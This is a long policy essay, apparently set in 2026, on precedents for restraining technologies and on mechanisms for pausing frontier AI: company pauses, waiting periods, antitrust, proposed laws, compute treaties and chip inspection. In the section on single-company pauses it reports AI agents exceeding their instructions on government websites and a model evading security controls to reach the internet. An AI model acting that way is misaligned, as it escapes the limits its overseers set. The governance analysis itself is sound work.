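The American ban is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. It is a short clause in the spending bill that stops the drug regulator from considering trials. A House subcommittee briefly dropped it in 2019, Scientific American reported. In 2025, three startups were considering creating gene-edited babies, and one of them, Preventive, has reportedly looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. The other two closed over money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and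 Society, but a founder of one has started a successor.

In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, arguing that there was "no compelling medical need" for it (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Researchers still edit embryos in the laboratory without starting pregnancies, so the technique keeps improving while the ban on using it remains, which is a mild form of overhang.

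### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972, it and many other countries signed a convention that bans developing or producing such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975 but had no formal system for checking compliance, as The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* points out.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian maker of drugs and vaccines with some forty sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation that American analysts doubted but could not disprove.

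A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the American and British governments protested the next year. According to slides from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat official Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the written denial to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, who replied that he knew none of it was true. President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992, nearly 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

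Even so, the cheating may have brought little military advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes historians who found that the Soviet Union never completed its system for delivering germs by long-range missile, and who could not establish what the programme was for. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. Most countries therefore had little reason to cheat. They would have more reason if a banned weapon seemed likely to decide a war.

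### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

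DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first opposed strict limits but came to support them as it developed substitutes it could sell. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Breaches are hard to hide because the gases mix into the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action.

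The phase-out of CFCs was the most successful of these cases, and it had the most favourable conditions. Customers wanted refrigerators and spray cans that worked, and did not care which gas they contained.

### Nuclear power

Each country could decide for itself whether to use nuclear power, because no treaty held it back. France went on building reactors, while Italians voted against them in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to close its own. Public opposition, strict regulation and rising costs reinforced one another.

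AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains what held back nuclear power. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Opposition and regulation then reduced the number of new plants and small experiments with new designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason to avoid it. Regulators had little reason to help, because the public blames them for an accident but gives them no credit for cheap power or for preventing deaths through cleaner air.

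AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. That seems high for the effect of regulation alone, since construction costs also depend on labour, financing and management.

### What lasting restraint has in common

| Technology | Who could defect | How others would find out | Substitute | What ended or preserved restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
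| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | any well-equipped biology laboratory | rumours, published results | other experiments; later, weakened bacteria | scientists agreed on safety rules after seven months |
| Human cloning and heritable editing, since the 1990s | fertility clinics, startups in permissive countries | a birth or an announcement | embryo screening, donors | criminal law, stigma and low medical demand have preserved it |
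| Biological weapons, since 1975 | any state with a vaccine industry | defectors, unusual outbreaks | nuclear and conventional weapons | low military value and stigma preserved it elsewhere, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| CFCs, since 1989 | chemical manufacturers | air samples | other gases | substitutes, trade limits and payments have preserved it |
| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | any country that wants reactors | visible construction | coal, gas, later wind and solar | cost, protest and regulation preserved it in some countries |

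Restraint has lasted longest where people could get most of what they wanted another way. It also helps if a few organisations control something everyone needs, as the NIH did with research money and a small group of companies did with CFC production. Reliable detection matters most when someone could gain by cheating in secret. Air samples exposed the illegal CFCs within about six years, whereas outsiders needed a defector to confirm the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

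Stigma can hold back a technology without any of this, but it can also disappear quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### Whether the restraint only reflects weak demand

People may have given up these technologies because they had little to gain from them, which AI Impacts considers the main reason to doubt its own cases. Replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but much of the wider benefit is better public health, which a power company cannot sell. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said that editing embryos to prevent disease had no real benefit, because screening already works, and that parents would want it for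 enhancements such as higher intelligence. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, which depends on a great many genes, so the ban on editing embryos has not yet faced strong demand.

The objection is strong. Recombinant DNA was the most useful of these technologies to the people who gave it up, and they gave it up for only seven months. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons, and the convention did not stop it. CFCs were very profitable but replaceable. None of the five cases shows people giving up a highly profitable, militarily decisive and irreplaceable technology for decades.

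However, restraint can itself weaken demand, as it did for nuclear power. Demand also depends on what people believe. Grace argues that a kind of AI that would be disastrous even for its creators is as useless to build as a machine nobody wants. But developers would have to believe this before they built it, and many expect to stay in control.

### How AI compares

Demand for AI is much stronger than it was for most of these technologies. Developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments expect military advantages. In a discussion of the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter argued that AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power because a company can train and release a model within a year and probably break even a few years later. The controllable tools that Aguirre favours might substitute for autonomous agents, but only if customers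 would accept them.

AI is also software, which is easy to copy. The United States used arms-export rules to limit private encryption until 1996, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as a precedent for restricting research. The precedent is not encouraging, because PGP, a free encryption program that the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet despite the rules. Supporters later published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case.

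The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so restraint is far easier before training than afterwards. Rules that worked as well as nuclear regulation might also not be good enough for AI. One illegal reactor adds a little to the total danger, but AI Impacts notes that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

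The supply of chips is the best reason for optimism about restraining AI. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. There are also few frontier developers and few researchers who can advance the frontier. Governments could therefore restrict training by controlling a small number of companies, much as they did with CFCs.

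Better algorithms will erode this advantage, perhaps very quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the higher rate, three years from now one chip could do what takes 100,000 chips today.

Rivals would also have to consider the terms fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a warning that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. An immediate freeze on frontier AI could lock in the American lead. Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because it gave them extra time and money, so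 a workable AI agreement might need to offer China something comparable.

Some opportunities to restrain AI, once lost, would be very hard to recover. Barnett thinks governments could still reverse a refusal to allow inspections or reduce the influence of AI companies, but would struggle to track chips once they had spread widely. Undoing the discovery of a better algorithm or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem by stopping before anyone had made the organisms they feared most.

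## How a slowdown could be imposed and enforced

In 1974, biologists agreed to stop their riskiest experiments, and the rules that followed worked because one agency funded most of the research. No single agency funds most AI research, so a slowdown would have to come from the companies, national law or a treaty. A company can stop within hours but controls only its own chips. Covering every large data centre worldwide could be done by treaty, but that would take long negotiations and many inspectors.

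### Pauses by single companies

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed work on the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. By 18 August it had also paused frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

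A shortage of chips makes a pause cheaper, because a developer can use the chips that the pause leaves idle to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan to save computing power.

OpenAI stopped training again later that month, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, and that it expected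 to pause again in future. In October it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models, but barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI decided when each pause began, what would end it and whether it had met that condition. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more formal test, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them, but OpenAI admits that AI will be harder to analyse as rigorously because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

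Outside evaluators have also begun to check the companies from inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which partly addresses Karpf's worry that evaluators will end up working for the companies they check. But OpenAI invited these assessors and set the terms. In Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators verify commitments and report incidents but have no power to stop a training run.

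### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

A company can easily withdraw a commitment it has imposed on itself, as Anthropic did. Its first safety policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause training if its models outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June it said it would expect to pause if its competitors verifiably did so too.

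In November Anthropic slowed down alone after all, delaying pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

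Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait longer, at first 60 to 90 days.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay these waits would cause, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up, so they are not independent.

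| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

The first two results columns show Lifland's medians, which he gives as single ranges for waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column is from Gould and Bostock.

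The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research every year, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Researchers who always work with a model that is 60 days old then lose

1 − 2<sup>−60/365</sup> ≈ 11%

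of their speed, and a 14-day wait costs them less than 3%. The loss would be greater if AI came to speed up research more steeply than that.

Postponing pretraining does even less, because other research continues. Using his model, Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Even then, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Both the voluntary wait and the proposed legal one fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

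A waiting period also needs a definition of a new model. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei proposes, a company could improve its research model in steps that were each too small to trigger the wait.

The waits can test whether a company can keep its best model away from its own researchers, and whether an evaluator could detect a failure to do so. That experience would be useful for stricter rules later.

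Competition limits how much a company will slow down on its own. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind, but their reaction to a delay of a few weeks says little about how they would react to losing the lead.

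### Agreements between rivals

The obvious solution is for the leading companies to slow down together, though they might break the law if they agreed to do so privately. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two rivals that agree to release fewer products or improve them more slowly look much like a cartel. Leading AI developers already face an antitrust lawsuit over coordination on a slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging".

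Two older cases show the antitrust risk for AI companies that agree to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI companies would have a better safety argument than the carmakers, but the engineers' case suggests that a safety argument might not protect them.

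Companies still have several legal ways to slow down. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, and say publicly what it is doing. They can jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law protects petitions to the government. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government could therefore arrange a joint pause fairly quickly, without waiting for a full system of regulation.

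### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

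President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for a company that breaks it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start. The accord might help outside evaluators get access to more companies, and it mentions possible future laws, but it does not slow any company's AI development.

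### What a law could require

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
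- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would limit how soon a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The government would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The most important power, in the second part, would let the government block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Most existing rules focus on models that companies sell. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Restricting sales would not have stopped the July break-ins, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests.

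Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was $47 billion, so it took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Blocking a model would be a much stronger threat than a fine of that size.

Officials would need a basis for deciding what to block. Amodei suggests blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects bitter disputes over every decision, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without judging how dangerous a model is. In Li Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting a company's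 research compute by three-quarters would halve its research speed.

A research cap has its own loophole, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. A company could disguise research as customer use, or use customers' data and feedback as a substitute for experiments. Inspectors would have to check both how many chips there were and what they were doing.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also agrees that it should still be possible to sue a company that obeys the law for harm it causes by carelessness. Lawsuits alone would be too weak, since a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is able to pay.

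OpenAI's position is less definite. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through both government intervention and joint action by companies, and promises detailed proposals soon. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be revised over time. Such a legal limit would need a way to measure intelligence beyond the human range.

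Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further, proposing a bill to ban superintelligence. It would face the same problem of definition, because officials would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. Much of the appeal of compute limits is that they apply to something a developer needs before it has the dangerous model.

The chances of any such law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January and call AI a top priority. President Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans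 would cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. A compulsory slowdown before 2029 therefore probably requires many Republicans to vote for it or Trump to change his mind.

### How long a halt in one country would hold

A country's laws bind only the companies within its reach. The AI Futures Project thinks it may still be good to begin with domestic regulation, even though an international deal comes first in its AI 2040 scenario. It is unclear how much time this would gain.

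Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, so downloadable models are probably not much further behind than Chinese models in general. Suppose American developers stopped today with a time horizon of 27 hours, and Chinese developers kept doubling theirs every four months.

| Time since the American halt | Downloadable models, if 6 months behind | Downloadable models, if 12 months behind |
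|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 months | 27 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 76 hours | 27 hours |
| 24 months | 611 hours | 216 hours |

Within 6 to 12 months, anyone with enough chips could run a model as good as the best one American companies were allowed to have. About a year later, free models would be about eight times ahead. Americans could download them unless the government also banned possession of the model files, which fit on a hard drive.

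The catch-up would probably be slower than the table shows. Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models and on rented Western chips, and a halt would leave them with no new American models to copy. If their doubling time lengthened to eight months, they would need a year to make up a six-month gap. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that the nearest rival would take about a year to catch up.

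Amodei would extend the lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and protecting weights and algorithms from theft. Mowshowitz identifies three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. If strict enough, these measures might extend a lead of several months to a year or two. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the United States cannot get that much time alone. Whether people think a treaty is necessary therefore depends largely on how long they think the slowdown must last.

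### Designs for an international halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favour a plan they call "Off Switch and Halt". Governments would first build an off switch, meaning the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would then use it to halt frontier development until that work could continue safely. The first stage needs less agreement than the second, because a government that doubts the danger could still help to build the off switch as a precaution.

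Researchers at MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited training by compute:

- Members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.
- Developers could carry out runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if they declared them and accepted monitoring.
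- Owners would have to keep any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored site.
- Members would also restrict research that made AI much more capable or made the treaty harder to check.

Existing AI services could continue under the treaty. If a country outside the coalition built dangerous AI, members could respond with measures as severe as sabotage or military force. Using these against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so in practice the treaty depends on both the United States and China wanting it.

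Anthony Aguirre's proposed limits are much looser. He would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed of a running system at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. The speed cap equals about 100,000 H100 chips, each doing about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. He would limit speed because a system that runs on more chips can think faster or work as more copies. Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has about 11 times the computing power that the speed cap allows, so one AI system could not legally use all of it.

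Aguirre's proposed cap on training compute is only about twice what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they passed the cap around the end of 2025. Aguirre set the cap above existing models, but in that case developers would now have to shrink their largest runs to comply, unless governments raised it.

### Counting, locating and inspecting chips

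Either treaty would need to show each side that the other was keeping to it. The inspectors' work would have four main steps.

To count new chips, inspectors would stay at the few factories that make advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and give every chip a recorded identity. They could check the number of chips leaving a factory against the number of silicon wafers entering it, which limits how many chips it can make. China is building up its own chip production, so inspectors would need access to factories there as well.

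Countries would declare the chips they already have. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales and customs records, and look for undeclared sites using satellite images and electricity data. A site with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and has to get rid of the heat. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building would be far harder to find.

Enforcers could check remotely that chips stay where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. A chip that stops answering may be broken, stolen or switched off, so someone would have to inspect it in person. The method fails if someone can extract the chip's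 secret key and answer from another machine.

*Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing.* The simplest arrangement is to switch them off and seal them, because a chip that uses no power is not training anything. If members want to keep using existing models, inspectors have to tell that use apart from training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the logged training and check whether it produces the recorded fingerprints.

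They would not have to check every chip. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, an inspection of 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however large the data centre. A developer that used only 0.1% of its chips would have a 74% chance of escaping the same inspection, but its secret run would have a tenth as much compute.

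Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so the main danger is a hidden stock of chips. Training usually runs at about 40% of a chip's full speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is why the draft treaty can exempt clusters that small. But 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the limit in three days. They would take four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4 and eight years to reach Aguirre's cap.

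A strict limit stops more of the dangerous models but requires a far more accurate count of chips. With a loose limit, inspectors could miss thousands of chips without much harm at first. No international body has yet carried out such inspections for AI chips, and companies will not want foreign inspectors to see their weights or algorithms. Much of the checking would have to be automatic, using equipment that both sides trusted. Engineers still have to build and test that equipment, which is a strong argument for starting work on the means to halt AI development before anyone has decided to use it.

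### How a fixed cap loses its force

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. This table shows the effect on a training cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the bottom of the range that Barnett cites.

| Years after the cap begins | Compute that today's methods would need to match the best legal model | Cap that would keep ability at the original level |
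|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

After three years, developers could legally train a model that today would require 27 times the compute the cap allows, or more than 50 times Grok 4's compute. A fixed cap would be a form of pacing rather than a halt, since it would stop growth in hardware but let software improve.

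To keep AI abilities from advancing, regulators would have to lower the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level over three years, and monitor correspondingly smaller data centres. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, but three years later about 11,000 would be enough for the same ability. Members would also have to negotiate each reduction, and any of them could refuse.

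MIRI's stricter limit would last longer. It is 1/500 of Grok 4's compute, so developers would need nearly six years to match Grok 4 legally at a threefold improvement each year, or about a year and a half at 60-fold a year, the top of Barnett's range.

The treaty itself would slow this erosion. Researchers find some improvements only through large experiments, which the cap would forbid, and MIRI's draft also directly restricts research on better algorithms. That restriction is the hardest to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a warehouse but have little to inspect when a few people work with a whiteboard and a small computer. People can also keep improving the tools around models they have already downloaded, without any large training run. A compute treaty could plausibly hold for several years, but it would need increasingly intrusive inspection to hold for decades.

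### What American and Chinese leaders have said

When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the leaders of the two countries that matter most to a slowdown agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, but they did not agree to limit AI. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. According to Condon, Trump told reporters after the meeting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

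Chinese leaders have been more willing to speak of restraint in general terms. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and objects to countries forming exclusive groups that hold back others' AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. Neither statement commits China to limiting training or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

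Amodei's plan may make such a commitment harder to get. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably see an agreement on those terms as a way to keep China behind. Export controls leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which Western suppliers would not control. If the United States offered to relax the controls in return for inspections, China would have a reason to accept inspections, but the United States would lose some of the lead that the controls protect.

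The hotline could still be a useful start. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, the two governments would need a quick way to establish that it was an accident. They would also learn from each other's incidents. But a halt would depend on knowing how many chips each government has and what it is training, and governments can report accidents without revealing either.

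## How likely each branch is

Few forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI plateau or a moratorium. Most have instead predicted when AI will reach some level of ability, or whether scaling alone will get it there. Someone who gives a late date may expect a technical barrier, a ban or merely gradual progress, so these forecasts need careful interpretation.

### What expert panels expect

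The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's early results, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two older surveys come from AI Impacts and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

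| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| 475 people, mostly academics, AAAI, published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce artificial general intelligence (AGI)? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| The same people | Should research aimed at AGI halt until people can fully control it? | 70% leaned against |
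| LEAP experts, 2025 | What share of the panel will say in 2030 that progress was slow, moderate or rapid? | 28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; median 2050 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | When will a model succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours? | 50% chance by 2030 |

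In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) wording, the average expert thought that 28% of panellists would say the world most resembled the slow-progress scenario. That is not the probability of slow progress, because someone certain of moderate progress could give the same answer if they expected 28% of their colleagues to choose "slow". The question also had no option for a plateau, so anyone who expected AI to stop improving would have had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The panel's probability of a plateau is therefore unknown.

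Under the 2026 question, AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Combining the 80% chance of AGI this century with the experts' conditional dates gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 20% chance of no AGI this century is the closest estimate in these surveys of the probability of a long plateau. But it covers bans, high running costs and disasters so severe that no panel could vote on the question, as well as technical barriers.

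The panel's forecasts of time horizons imply a severe slowdown. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. That means doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, then only about every three years. Few experts could have had a reason to expect such an abrupt change in January 2027, so they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

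METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If time horizons double every four months, a model would reach eight hours in late 2026. Superforecasters did a little better, with a median forecast of 2028, while the public's median was 2037.

AI has also outpaced other forecasts. Murphy and colleagues reported a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030.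 AI reached that standard in 2025.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That rules out a serious moratorium, so the survey's date reflects only technical difficulty. The date was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The AAAI result on scaling has held up in the narrow sense that nobody has produced AGI by scaling alone, but it is poor evidence of a plateau because developers have since added other methods. The AAAI result on halting research predates the July 2026 break-ins and that month's statement by employees of AI companies.

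Most of these misses were in the same direction, which is a reason to discount the panels' slower forecasts. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 of a level on a ten-level scale of technologies' importance. In 2026 they still gave about a 30% chance that its impact would be smaller than electricity's. That could happen because AI plateaus, but also because organisations are slow to use capable AI.

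### Individual views in late 2026

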